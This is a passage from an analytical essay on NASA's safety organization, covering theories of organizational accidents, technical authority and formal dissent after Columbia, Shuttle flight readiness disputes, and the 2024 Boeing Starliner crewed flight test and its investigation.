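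Their clearest example is the Mars Polar Lander, an uncrewed NASA probe. Its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew they would. In line with its requirements, the software interpreted the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. The probe crashed although the legs, the software and the engines had all worked as specified.

Columbia illustrates the distinction between reliability and safety better than Challenger does. The wing panel that broke was not an unreliable part. It exceeded its specification, but the specification had not allowed for foam strikes. On Challenger, the O-rings failed to seal. Leveson and colleagues use the O-rings to make a separate point about backups. A second ring helps if the two rings fail independently, but the failure of the first led to the failure of the second, and trust in the backup had made managers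 more willing to launch in the cold.

They go too far, and misread high-reliability theory as the board did, in claiming that it expects no accidents as long as every person and part performs reliably. They are more convincing about delegation. A junior sailor on an aircraft carrier may stop a landing without asking anyone but has no authority to order one, and stopping is nearly always safe over open sea. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may cross the path of another aircraft taking off. NASA had a safe option like the carrier's on the evening before Challenger's launch, when any engineer with the sailor's authority could have stopped the countdown, but it had no such option once the boosters were lit.

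### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts first list the constraints that keep a system safe, then map who is supposed to enforce each one, from technicians up to Congress, and what feedback those people receive. They also examine each person's beliefs about the state of the system, called a "process model", and ask what pressures will weaken the controls over time.

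NASA had the right constraint for the foam from the start but did not enforce it. Leveson and colleagues give the example of a manager who believes that foam is only a matter for repair between flights, and who can therefore make decisions that are sensible given that belief but still endanger the crew. Better information might have corrected the belief, but managers did not get it from NASA's records or meetings. On this analysis, urging managers to care more about safety would have achieved little unless NASA also improved the flow of information and gave somebody the power to enforce the constraint.

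The approach also covers slow decline. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe a panel that NASA created in 1981 to review Shuttle hazards, with members drawn from its safety organizations. The Shuttle programme asked to send advisers, who became members after a few years and then began to lead the panel. By 2000 the programme office was responsible for the panel, and programme representatives outnumbered the safety engineers. By then the panel could review only problems outside previous experience, which excluded foam. A proposal to take away the safety engineers' votes failed after an uproar.

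Dulac and colleagues drew this kind of decline as feedback loops. Meeting a launch target raises expectations, which adds pressure to launch more. Safety work delays launches, so managers under pressure cut it. Because accidents do not follow at once, the cuts look harmless, and managers cut again. One remedy they suggested was to have an outside body enforce safety standards that the programme cannot relax when money or time runs short.

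Leveson's team built a larger model of NASA's plan to return to the Moon. In the simulations, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because haste led to rework, and made the design much less safe. Early attention to safety saved time and money in the model. The results surprised managers, who found the analysis persuasive. But the results depend on which feedback loops the modellers included, and no real-world comparison has tested them. STAMP is also weak as an explanation because almost any accident looks like inadequate control once it has happened. Its practical value depends on whether analysts can find the weak controls before an accident.

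### Perrow's categories

Charles Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident, or system accident, in which failures interact in ways nobody anticipated. He distinguished these from component failure accidents, in which one failure leads to another along a foreseeable path. By these definitions, Columbia was not a system accident either, because NASA had foreseen that debris could damage the orbiter.

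Leveson and colleagues criticize Perrow's chart of industries, noting that airliners have a very good safety record although he ranks them as complex and tightly coupled, and that mining has always been dangerous although he ranks it as much less complex. Perrow admitted in a note that he might have inferred some systems' complexity and tight coupling from their accident rates, which would make his argument circular. The critics' claim that spacecraft designs are loosely coupled is hard to accept for a Shuttle during its first two minutes of flight. Perrow seems to have been right that a launch has little slack, but neither the Challenger nor the Columbia crew died because of an interaction that nobody could have foreseen.

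### In defence of the board

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used traits from the literature on high-reliability organizations to assess NASA, but never classified NASA as one. Comparing an organization with that standard can reveal its weaknesses even if it will never fully meet the standard. Several of the traits do not require mature technology. However experimental the Shuttle was, Linda Ham could have asked the engineers whether they wanted pictures, and the size of the foam could have appeared at the top of a slide.

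This defence is weaker for the board's model organizations. If NASA's rules on waivers had been as strict as those of the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, it would have had to stop flying. Leveson and colleagues call SUBSAFE the only organization they had found that always puts safety first, and they attribute this partly to its narrow task. SUBSAFE covers only preventing flooding and recovering from it, and the Navy has had losses from other causes since the programme began. The board would have answered Boin and Schulman better if it had separated the habits NASA could adopt at once from those that depend on a settled design.

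### What evidence would decide it

The Shuttle's record after Columbia cannot settle the dispute. The Shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but the chance of that would have been about 68 per cent even if the risk had stayed at two losses in 113 flights.

A better test would compare organizations that were all developing dangerous technology, such as flight-test centres, new rocket companies and the nuclear navy in its first years. If those with the traits the board recommended to NASA lost fewer vehicles and people, the board was right. If the traits made no difference until the technology had matured, Boin and Schulman were right that the traits belong to a different kind of organization. Researchers would have to choose the cases before looking at the accidents, which few in this field have done.

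Leveson's claim is easier to test because it doesn't require waiting for a disaster. Analysts could list a programme's weak controls in advance, and others could then check whether its next serious anomalies came from those controls more often than from the parts the programme itself had listed as critical.

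## Technical authority and formal dissent after Columbia, 2003–2011

While scholars argued over whether NASA could ever be highly reliable, the agency changed who could waive a requirement and how a worried engineer could appeal. It made these changes in stages, abandoning its first version of technical authority within about two years.

### The engineering centre and the warrant holders

NASA began setting up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center before the Columbia board published its report in August 2003. The centre's specialists independently assess technical problems anywhere in the agency and work for the chief engineer rather than for a programme. *NPR 7120.5D*, NASA's 2007 rules for managing space projects, requires programmes to give the centre the data it asks for and respond to its findings.

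Technical authority took longer to set up. SpaceNews quoted NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, calling it one of the board's most difficult organizational recommendations. In 2004 he hired Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral, to establish it. The chief engineer then issued warrants to individual experts, each covering either a system, such as the orbiter, or an engineering discipline across the agency. Warrant holders set the technical requirements in their area and decided on waivers. Headquarters funded this work, so no programme manager controlled it. On matters of human safety a warrant holder had the same standing as the programme manager, and headquarters settled any disagreement between them.

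Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) described private complaints about the length of the risk evaluations as the Shuttle moved to the launch pad that April. Wayne Hale, by then chair of the mission management team, praised the warrant holders for "a serious independent engineering evaluation". The complaints are mildly encouraging, since reviewers who simply approved the programme's charts would not have caused delays.

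### Twelve conditions out of fifteen

The Columbia board wanted NASA to carry out 15 of its 29 recommendations before the next launch. NASA appointed an outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, to check the work. In June 2005 the group's *Executive Summary* (2005) concluded that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15.

The other three concerned the hazard that had destroyed Columbia. The external tank still shed debris that could cripple an orbiter. NASA had dropped its long-term plan to toughen the orbiter after the president decided to retire the Shuttle by 2010. The group also found, by a slim margin, that astronauts had no dependable way to repair a damaged wing in orbit.

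Several of the 12 would nevertheless have helped Columbia's crew. NASA had more and better cameras to film the launch. Astronauts would use sensors on a long boom to scan the wings' leading edges on the second day of flight. Managers now had security clearances and a standing agreement to obtain images from intelligence satellites. For the next two flights, the crew of a damaged orbiter could shelter on the space station until another Shuttle came. The mission management team had rehearsed such emergencies in more than ten live exercises, and the task group warned NASA not to let these skills decline again.

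The group was more lenient about organization. It counted the recommendation on reorganizing as met because NASA had a mature plan, although it noted continuing resistance to technical authority within the agency. NASA openly refused to make the safety offices at its centres report directly to headquarters, and the group sympathized. The group left culture out of its verdict because the Columbia board had made no specific recommendation about it. Congress, however, required the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to cover NASA's culture in a yearly report.

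### What seven members saw

Seven members of the task group thought the score was too flattering. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, described what they had observed over two years of meetings with NASA. They wrote before the Shuttle flew again, so the outcome of that flight did not influence them.

They complained mainly about launch dates. Less than a month after the accident, NASA was planning to fly again that July, and it then postponed the launch repeatedly, often to a date only a few months away. Engineers therefore chose whatever they could finish quickly. They picked the tile repair material, for example, because it would be available soon, though nobody thought it was the best. Many engineers told the group they would have chosen differently if they had known they had two years.

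In its haste, NASA told the external tank's engineers to prevent any debris that would hit the orbiter with more than 1,500 foot-pounds of energy, a figure from computer models that nobody had validated. The debris that struck Columbia's wing had hit with about 12,700 foot-pounds. The engineers modified the tanks to meet the new limit, but tests on real carbon panels then showed that the panels could not reliably survive an impact of 1,500 foot-pounds.

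In February 2005 analysts compared the impacts that parts of the orbiter could withstand with those they might receive, using worst-case assumptions throughout. In almost every case, the possible impact exceeded what the part could withstand. The next day the programme proposed using best estimates wherever the worst case gave an unfavourable result. In March the group asked whether the tank would change once the models were complete, and was told, "that's why we're changing the models so we don't have to change the tank."

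There was a case for the change, because everyone agreed that so many worst cases were unlikely to coincide, but the programme made it only after seeing results it did not like. During a later review, it also relaxed the threshold for calling a risk remote. Crippen and colleagues thought NASA had encouraged its staff to speak up without changing who decided: "More people were talking, but not many more were listening." They also reported that managers had been slow to treat ice from the tank as potentially critical debris. Independent technical authority should have made the administrator's intervention unnecessary, but Michael Griffin, who succeeded O'Keefe in April 2005, had to insist personally that they do so. He delayed the launch until July so that workers could fit a heater.

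Seven people made these observations and chose examples to illustrate a point, and many of the examples concern missing paperwork. The observations are still the most detailed outside account of how NASA's managers behaved after the accident.

Discovery launched on 26 July 2005, on STS-114. A piece of foam weighing about a pound broke off the tank, from a long ramp that shielded cables and pipes from the airflow. It weighed more than half as much as the piece that destroyed Columbia. Discovery came home safely, but NASA did not launch another Shuttle for almost a year.

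### Technical authority, second version

Griffin replaced the warrant holders with three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health, which ran through NASA's existing departments. In each, authority passed from the administrator to a chief officer at headquarters and then to named people at the centres. A programme's chief engineer, for example, held engineering authority for that programme. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explained that such a person's funding and performance reviews came from outside the programme. The engineers who did the detailed design and analysis had no technical authority, and the programme paid for their work.

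The arrangement gave authority to people who were close to the hardware and had a whole engineering department behind them, which a lone warrant holder might lack. But it made that authority less separate from the project. NASA let a project's chief engineer serve as its systems engineering manager, although another engineer then had to agree to certain waivers.

The technical authorities' strongest power was over their own requirements. Suppose NASA's engineering standards require a tank to withstand twice its working pressure, and a project decides to design for three times the working pressure. The project may later return to twice the working pressure without outside approval, but it needs a waiver from the technical authority to go lower. If the authority refuses, the project must accept the refusal, appeal, or withdraw its request.

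This covered less than the Columbia board had wanted. A programme could still change a requirement it had set for itself, as long as the change did not breach a higher standard. The rule that no dangerous debris should come off the tank was in the Shuttle programme's own specification. On a plain reading, then, the programme could still have relaxed the rule on foam, and the technical authority could only have objected.

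### How a dissent travels upward

For decisions that involved no waiver, NASA created a formal route for dissent open to every team member. According to NASA's training course *Technical Authority* (2007), members of a decision-making board could agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or dissent. A dissenter had to believe that the decision should change for the good of NASA and that the matter was important enough to raise with higher management.

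The two sides then wrote a joint statement of the facts they agreed on, their differing positions and their recommendations. In urgent cases they could present the dispute orally. The manager decided, recorded the reasons and gave them to the dissenter. The dissenter could appeal to the next level and eventually to the administrator. At each level the programme's managers and the technical authority tried to agree, and if they never reached agreement, the administrator decided.

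A manager could go ahead with the work while a dissent was under appeal, after telling the next level up. That is tolerable for a design that engineers can change later, but less so for a launch, which cannot be undone. Only the chief of safety or a delegate could suspend an operation outright, and only in an extreme case.

Under these rules Rodney Rocha would have had somewhere to send his unsent email about the photographs of Columbia's wing, though he would have had to act quickly to leave time for a rescue. He would also have had to declare that he could not support his superiors' decision, and NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* warned staff that a formal dissent was "a big deal". The middle choice, to disagree but support the decision, gave reluctant people an easy way to avoid a formal dissent, since senior managers might never hear of their disagreement. By 2023, NASA's training course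 *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* offered only two choices, to agree and support the decision or to disagree and not support it.

### STS-121: the administrator overrules his chief engineer

After the foam loss on STS-114, NASA removed the long ramps. Smaller pieces of foam, called ice-frost ramps, still covered more than thirty metal brackets that held pipes and cables to the tank. Engineers had found cracks beneath this foam and designed a replacement, but a large chunk of the new foam blew off in a wind tunnel, where the old design lost only a little. NASA decided to fly the old design on STS-121, Discovery's next flight, and keep working on a better one. According to Spaceflight Now, head of safety Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese already opposed sending the tank to Florida.

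The largest piece known to have come off an ice-frost ramp weighed 0.09 pounds. Models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and, at the worst place and time, do catastrophic damage. The programme therefore rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic". Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that no Shuttle had ever flown with a hazard that NASA had formally classed as unacceptable.

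The flight readiness review for STS-121 took place on 16 and 17 June 2006. Kestenbaum (2006) reported that about 20 senior officials voted and only O'Connor and Scolese opposed the launch. *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quoted a propulsion engineering group from three centres that also considered the risk unacceptable.

Griffin overruled the two men and explained why to reporters, in remarks that Spaceflight Now's *Shuttle launch date set despite safety objections* (2006) printed in full. He did not believe the rating, because the ramps had not caused a loss in 113 Shuttle flights. He also argued that foam could not endanger the crew on the way up. If it damaged the orbiter, he said, the new cameras and sensors would show it, and the astronauts could attempt a repair or wait on the station for rescue. He wanted to finish the station before the Shuttle's retirement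 in 2010 without cramming six flights into the last year. He accepted that he was risking the programme, and said he would shut it down if NASA lost another orbiter.

The argument about the rating was partly about the word "probable". The engineers meant that a disaster was probable over about 100 flights with the old design. If "probable" means at least an even chance, the risk was at least 0.7 per cent per flight, or about 1 in 145. At that minimum rate, the chance of a disaster in the 16 flights Griffin expected would have been about 1 in 10, so he was right that it was not probable. But the chance of 113 flights without one would have been 46 per cent, so the flight record did not show that the engineers were wrong. Hale, by now the Shuttle programme manager, agreed with the rating because he thought a risk of this size needed a decision from above him, but he recommended flying a few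 times while engineers improved the design.

O'Connor and Scolese had to sign a certificate stating that they concurred with the launch. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reports that both crossed out the printed words and wrote that they were "no go" because NASA might lose the vehicle, but that they did not intend to appeal. Scolese's reason for not appealing was that the crew could take refuge on the station. O'Connor had once resigned from the Shuttle programme in protest, but this time he "was not going to lie down in the flame trench". He told reporters that he considered the risk to the crew acceptable but the risk to the orbiter unacceptable, and that he had voted no so that somebody with the authority to accept that risk would make the decision.

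Their explanation is coherent, but it depends on a rescue by a second Shuttle, which would have flown with the same foam. O'Connor conceded that launching it would be a hard decision. Normally a dissent would have led to another meeting at a higher level, but Griffin had sat through the review himself, so the objectors had nobody left to appeal to and the question was not reviewed by anyone new.

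NASA still handled this dispute far better than the one over the O-rings. In 1986 the Shuttle programme manager never heard about the engineers' objections. In 2006 the two most senior technical officials put their objections in writing, and the person who accepted the risk gave his reasons in public, admitted that the models were poor, and limited his approval to a few flights. Boin and Schulman would ask for something close to this from an organization that seeks reliability while accepting risk. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely. The objectors had also thought this the most likely outcome, so the flight did not show who had been right.

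### STS-119: the engineers prevail

In November 2008 a small piece broke off a valve while Endeavour climbed to orbit. No such valve had broken in flight before. Each orbiter had three of them, which sent hydrogen gas back to the external tank to keep it at the right pressure. The other two valves compensated, but a loose fragment could puncture the pipe and let hydrogen into the engine compartment. NASA had only twelve certified valves, including those of the same type as the broken one, and nobody had made new ones for years.

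Discovery was due to fly next, on STS-119. Engineers looked for cracks in other valves, but microscopes revealed small cracks only on a polished surface, and a polished valve was no longer certified to fly (Kohut and Cohen, 2013, *Getting to "Yes"*). At the first readiness review, on 3 February 2009, engineers from Johnson Space Center said they could not yet estimate how likely a valve was to break.

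The second review, on 20 February, lasted about fourteen hours. *STS-119* (Bergin, 2009) quotes the Shuttle programme's written recommendation to "accept the risks" and fly. Testers had fired fragments into a copy of the pipe without puncturing it, but engineers still worried about a sharp bend five inches from each valve, which a fragment might hit at more than 600 miles per hour. New results arrived during the meeting, and some entries on a chart of safety margins were still marked as to be determined. Then Gene Grush, an engineer, took a call from a test centre in Mississippi and had to tell the room that the centre's staff had used fragments of the wrong material, which was too soft for a fair test.

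Bill Gerstenmaier, who chaired the meeting, reminded everyone how a delay would affect the station's schedule, which some heard as pressure. He then gave each group forty minutes to confer and asked for its vote. The engineering and safety organizations and some centre directors voted against launching. Harwood (2009), in *Shuttle launch put on hold*, reported that Gerstenmaier and the programme manager, John Shannon, both favoured launching but were in the minority. They postponed the flight.

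During the delay, Charles Bryson, an engineer at Marshall, tried finding cracks with an electrical probe, a method others had dismissed because the probe's head was too big for the valve. The results were promising, and together with a team at Johnson that had better equipment, he could check valves without polishing them. They also found that small cracks grew too slowly to cause a failure within one flight. A third review approved the launch on 6 March, and Discovery flew safely nine days later.

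Kohut and Cohen, writing in NASA's own magazine, present the case as proof that the review process worked, and the facts largely support them. On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's managers went off to confer and overruled their engineers. At this review, the engineers cast their own votes when they came back, although they had not proved that the valve would fail.

NASA's decision to wait in 2009 but not in 2006 may reflect different circumstances as well as a greater willingness to listen. Waiting was more attractive in 2009 because the missing tests would take weeks, while in 2006 nobody had a better ramp or knew when one would be ready. A broken valve could also have killed the crew during the climb, when they could not shelter on the station. Griffin faced two votes against flying in 2006, when most of the room was in favor, whereas Gerstenmaier would have had to overrule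 a majority in 2009.

### Twenty-two safe flights

All 22 Shuttle flights after Columbia were safe, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because such a run was about 68 per cent likely even at the old accident rate. If the risk had fallen to the 1 in 90 that NASA later estimated for 2011, the chance would have been only a little higher, at 78 per cent. To rule out the old rate with 95 per cent confidence, NASA would have needed 168 safe flights in a row, more flights than the Shuttle ever made.

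The flights also could not show which change had helped. NASA had removed the foam that destroyed Columbia and begun inspecting the wings in orbit, and both measures would have protected crews regardless of how managers treated dissent.

The two readiness reviews are better evidence about dissent because they show what people did when they disagreed. In both, the objectors spoke plainly to the decision-maker, who answered them. But everyone present already knew that foam and broken valves were dangerous, and NASA had stopped launches over obvious dangers before Columbia too. The reviews therefore don't show whether NASA would now listen to an engineer with a vague worry about a familiar, seemingly minor problem.

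## Boeing Starliner and the decision to return it without its crew, 2014–2026

The Shuttle's retirement in 2011 left NASA without a spacecraft to carry its astronauts to the space station. NASA bought seats on Russia's Soyuz, for as much as $90 million each, while two American companies developed capsules that it would hire but not own. One of the capsules, Boeing's Starliner, first flew with a crew in June 2024. Several of its thrusters failed as it approached the station, and NASA returned it to Earth without its crew three months later. Starliner's thrusters had also failed on earlier flights without doing serious harm. The case therefore shows how NASA now treats familiar faults like those that preceded both Shuttle accidents.

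### Hiring a spacecraft

In 2014 NASA awarded Boeing a $4.2 billion contract and SpaceX a $2.6 billion one. Both companies agreed to have vehicles ready for astronauts by 2017, according to *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, an article from NASA's Office of Inspector General. NASA wanted two different vehicles so that it would still have one if a fault grounded the other.

The prices were fixed, so a company that overspent had to cover most of the difference. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reported that Starliner's extra costs had passed $2 billion by 2025 and that Boeing bore most of them. A fixed price gives the company a reason to work efficiently, but also to resist any test or redesign it thinks it can do without.

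The companies designed, owned and operated the capsules, while NASA reviewed their evidence and decided whether to certify the vehicles for astronauts. This moved NASA further from oversight to insight than the 1996 Shuttle contract, under which it still owned the vehicles. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said this "limited-touch" approach had left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify a crewed spacecraft with confidence. He added that NASA had not applied the distinction between insight and oversight consistently.

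The NASA inspector general's June 2026 audit, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing at first, because the company had long experience and was using components that had already flown. NASA had therefore accepted unrealistic launch dates. It also did not use its limited contractual rights to data from Boeing's flight-simulator training, so it never fully analysed the failures in those simulations.

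### The thrusters before 2024

Starliner consists of a crew module, which is the capsule that lands, and a service module behind it that carries most of the propulsion system. Its first flight to orbit, in 2019, had nobody aboard. A coding error made it fire its thrusters at the wrong time, and it used so much fuel that it could not reach the International Space Station. In 2021 stuck valves prevented the second flight from launching. That flight took place in 2022, again without a crew, and Starliner reached the station, but three service module thrusters failed during the mission.

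NASA and Boeing investigated these problems without fully determining their causes. Aerospace America quoted Isaacman as saying that investigators often "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause", applied a fix, or accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly. He said some diagnoses were wrong.

Even before the 2019 flight, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than the temperatures at which Boeing had qualified them, or shown that they worked. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reported that NASA nevertheless accepted the risk of thruster trouble on the crewed flight. Investigators later concluded that NASA had done so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues" and had misjudged how serious those issues were.

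Diane Vaughan's concept of the normalization of deviance fits this history fairly well, because thrusters had failed on both earlier flights and both capsules had landed safely. One difference is that both were uncrewed test flights, which engineers fly to find faults. NASA's mistake was to fly the next test with a crew before it understood the faults found on the previous one.

The system that fires to bring Starliner out of orbit also had a weakness. NASA required it to have two-fault tolerance, meaning that it would still work after any two failures, but it did not meet this requirement. SpaceQ (2026), which reprinted the investigators' summary, reported that the flaw dated from early in the design but was not identified until preparations for the crewed launch.

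### Five thrusters and a Teflon seal

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, both experienced NASA astronauts, launched on 5 June 2024 for a mission of eight to 14 days. As they approached the station the next day, five of the service module's 28 small steering thrusters stopped working. Starliner could no longer move forwards and had less control over where its nose was pointing. Wilmore flew it by hand for a time while controllers in Houston worked on the thrusters. They recovered four of the five, and Starliner docked.

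The investigators praised the decision to dock. Backing away for another attempt, or returning directly to Earth, could have worsened the thruster problems and put the crew in greater danger.

Starliner's thrusters overheated and lost thrust, but they had not broken. Each one burns fuel with an oxidizer, and valves control the flow of both. Inside each valve is a poppet, a small rod with Teflon seals that moves to open or close the passage. The thrusters sit close together in housings called doghouses, which trap heat, and frequent firing adds more. When the Teflon gets too hot, it swells and bulges into the passage, which engineers call extrusion, and less oxidizer gets through. The heat can also turn some of the oxidizer to vapour before it reaches the combustion chamber. Both effects reduce the thrust and the pressure in the chamber. Starliner's software detected that the pressure was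 outside its limits and stopped using the thrusters. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) explains that by October 2026 engineers had also found a design and manufacturing defect that left the seals poorly held in place.

Starliner also leaked helium, which pressurizes its propulsion system, from seven of the service module's eight helium manifolds. The leaks probably occurred because contact with the oxidizer had degraded the seals.

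### The summer of 2024

Once the crew had docked, NASA had time to test the capsule's thrusters. Engineers fired them in orbit and ran ground tests at White Sands in New Mexico, which showed the Teflon swelling. They still could not predict how much firing a thruster could take before it lost thrust. This mattered most for the burn to leave orbit, when the larger engines slow Starliner and the small thrusters keep it pointing the right way.

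On 2 August, Boeing publicly declared its confidence that Starliner could bring the crew home. By then it had stopped appearing at NASA's briefings. Many at NASA were less certain. Russ DeLoach, NASA's chief of safety, told reporters in mid-August that he was focused on "combating organizational silence", even if that slowed things down. He was responding partly to rumours of formal dissents. According to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024), officials said no one could have dissented yet because no decision had been made. DeLoach recalled that when managers asked whether people had enough data to decide, most said more work was needed.

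On 24 August NASA's leaders decided that Starliner would return without its crew. Wilmore and Williams would stay on the station until early 2025 and come home on SpaceX's Crew Dragon. To free two seats, NASA removed Zena Cardman and Stephanie Wilson from the next Dragon crew less than a month before launch. Jim Free, NASA's associate administrator, said engineers still did not fully understand the physics inside the thrusters. For Ken Bowersox, who ran space operations, the important point was that "we just don't know how much we can use the thrusters".

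Nobody had shown that Starliner's thrusters would fail on the way down, but in 2024 the people who wanted to put the crew on board had to show that it was safe, and they could not. On the night before Challenger's launch, a similar lack of proof of failure had counted in favour of flying.

That was the outcome, but many of those involved did not experience the debate that way. Some later told investigators that NASA had seemed to need proof that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove that it was safe. So the burden of proof was still in dispute during the meetings, more than twenty years after Columbia, even if the final decision placed it correctly.

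NASA had an alternative in 2024 that it had lacked in 2003, since the astronauts were already in a safe place and another vehicle could collect them. But this does not fully explain the decision, because in 1986 NASA could have waited for a warmer day with much less disruption. The choice in 2024 kept two people in space for months longer than planned, took two others off their flight and embarrassed Boeing, a major contractor. It also helped that the thrusters had failed in plain view that June on the same spacecraft, which made the fault hard to dismiss.

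### An empty landing

Starliner landed at White Sands just after midnight on 7 September. Two service-module thrusters ran hotter than expected but kept working. A different type of thruster, on the crew module, failed to fire during the descent. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's Commercial Crew Program, said a backup had prevented any loss of performance, and officials agreed astronauts aboard would have landed safely.

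The investigators later described the same failure as more serious. Losing one thruster left the capsule with zero fault tolerance, and a failure of the remaining thruster for that axis "would have resulted in a loss of crew". Stich's account was also accurate, but it described only what had happened. The likely cause was corrosion from leftover propellant, which was unrelated to the Teflon seals. NASA's August decision to return the capsule without its crew had therefore protected them from a fault it did not know about, as well as from the one it had spent the summer studying.

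The safe landing is weak evidence of whether NASA had been too cautious. One success is compatible with any risk up to 95 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for the Shuttle. Stich seemed to understand this. He said it was hard to watch a successful landing without the crew, but he still thought the decision was right because NASA had not been confident about the thrusters.

### What the interviews added

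In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team to investigate the flight. The team finished in November, and Isaacman released its report of more than 300 pages on 19 February 2026, with many technical details blacked out. The sections on organization rely on 66 interviews with people ranging from senior managers to line engineers.

They named three root causes. NASA had taken a hands-off approach at the start of the programme, so it knew too little about the spacecraft. Boeing's systems engineering, the work of making sure all the parts function together, had been inadequate, so the thrusters operated outside the conditions for which they had been qualified. And the Commercial Crew Program was so committed to having two successful companies that it accepted more risk.

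The schedule made these problems worse. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 of 60 months within six months of a planned launch, because the date kept slipping a little at a time. Isaacman said that more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Central Florida Public Media, 2026). Repeated short delays had also pushed engineers towards quick repairs before the Shuttle's return to flight in 2005. Starliner's valves now need a redesign that will not fly before 2028, a job no team would start while it expected to launch within six months.

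Interviewees also described the summer's meetings differently from how managers had in public. In September 2024 Stich told reporters, "I would not characterize it as heated." He acknowledged some tension but said it had not been "a yelling screaming kind of meeting". People who attended told the investigators that there was "yelling in meetings", and one called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Several brought up the unprofessional behaviour without being asked.

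The accounts may partly concern different meetings. Stich was describing the discussions that led to a unanimous decision, while Roulette reported for Reuters that many interviewees said the worst arguments came early in the mission. Investigators also interviewed people months later, when everyone knew how the flight had ended. But so many people volunteered the same complaint that Stich's account was at best incomplete, and anyone relying on NASA's 2024 briefings would have thought the process much healthier than it was.

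The shouting at least showed that people were disagreeing openly, which hardly anybody did about Columbia's wing. The more serious complaints were about how the meetings were run. The mission management team published no agenda, so people went to every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the crew would come home. Technical teams had too little time between meetings to analyse their data. Some interviewees thought that managers at NASA and Boeing presented data so optimistically that it amounted to lobbying, and one said that arguing the other side was like "pushing a rock uphill". NASA's dissent procedure lets engineers take an objection as far as the administrator, but it does little for those who are too tired or discouraged to use it.

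The investigators finished their work before Isaacman took office, so their findings do not depend on his opinion of his predecessors. Isaacman had flown twice on Crew Dragon, Starliner's competitor, but he put much of the blame on NASA, which had accepted Starliner and launched the crew. He said the failure of leadership went "right up to the administrator of NASA", who in 2024 was Bill Nelson.

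### Twenty-one months to call it a mishap

NASA sorts accidents by severity. The worst class, Type A, covers the loss of a crewed vehicle, damage of $2 million or more, or an unexpected departure from controlled flight, with some exceptions. For an event short of an accident, NASA can declare a high-visibility close call, which also leads to an investigation. It did so for the uncrewed 2019 flight. In 2024, when a Starliner carrying two people partly lost control near an occupied station, NASA declared neither an accident nor a high-visibility close call.

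NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap only when it released the investigation in February 2026, which the inspector general counted as a 21-month delay. Isaacman said the cost had exceeded the $2 million threshold for that class "by a factor of 100". He was careful not to compare the flight with Challenger or Columbia, which are also Type A mishaps. The class also includes an accident shortly before his announcement, in which a NASA research aircraft landed with its wheels up and nobody was hurt.

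At the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's public meeting in December 2025, members argued that the delay in declaring a mishap had left people unsure who had the authority to decide what. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said that declaring a mishap soon after docking would have "dramatically improved" communication about that authority and about how to decide on the crew's return. Slashdot's *Safety Panel Says NASA Should Have Taken Starliner Incident More Seriously* (2025), relaying a report by Ars Technica, noted that the public's uncertainty about how serious the problems were had also spread through NASA's workforce.

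The investigators found similar confusion. The Commercial Crew Program, the station programme and Boeing had overlapping roles, and NASA staff outside the commercial programme felt excluded from important decisions. A formal declaration would have changed the starting point of the debate, though it would not have helped anyone understand the thrusters sooner. Managers would have been deciding what to do with a vehicle that had just had an official accident, and its advocates would have found it harder to treat clearing it to land as routine. Another reason for the label, according to the investigators, is that it puts an event into the databases where later engineers look for precedents.

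NASA's rules were partly to blame. The auditors found the reporting requirements ambiguous, and a manager might plausibly have argued that a spacecraft that temporarily lost some control before docking had not departed from controlled flight. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) lists clearer rules among the six recommendations that NASA accepted.

### Did the reforms work?

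There is a good case that NASA's leaders had learned from Columbia. After that accident, NASA had tried to teach its managers to draw out doubts, and in 2024 the chief of safety was publicly asking for them. Leaders waited for tests, admitted what they did not know and chose the safer vehicle against Boeing's wishes. NASA also investigated its own culture, even though the crew had survived. Klotz remarked in *NASA Leadership Lapse Compromised Safety In Starliner Crew Flight Test* that NASA had historically received this kind of criticism only after a fatal accident.

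The case against them rests on the launch. NASA accepted the thruster risk even though it had all the technical authorities and dissent procedures it had set up after Columbia and had seen the problem on two earlier flights. The station could protect the crew only if Starliner reached it, and for a time on 6 June Starliner could not dock. Isaacman said that if controllers had not recovered the thrusters, the outcome "could have been very, very different".

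The decision to launch was a harder test than the decision to return Starliner without its crew, and NASA did badly on it. As with the O-rings and the foam, managers had accepted a recurring fault between flights, when no emergency forced them to look at it. The return decision shows that NASA had become better at handling a fault that everybody recognized as serious, though it had shown some of that ability in 2009, when it delayed a Shuttle launch over broken valves.

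NASA's policy of having two companies carry its astronauts made managers eager to see Starliner succeed, which helped to put the crew at risk. But it also allowed NASA to return Starliner without its crew, because Crew Dragon was available to bring them home. They landed on 18 March 2025, after 286 days in space.

### The same contract, another capsule

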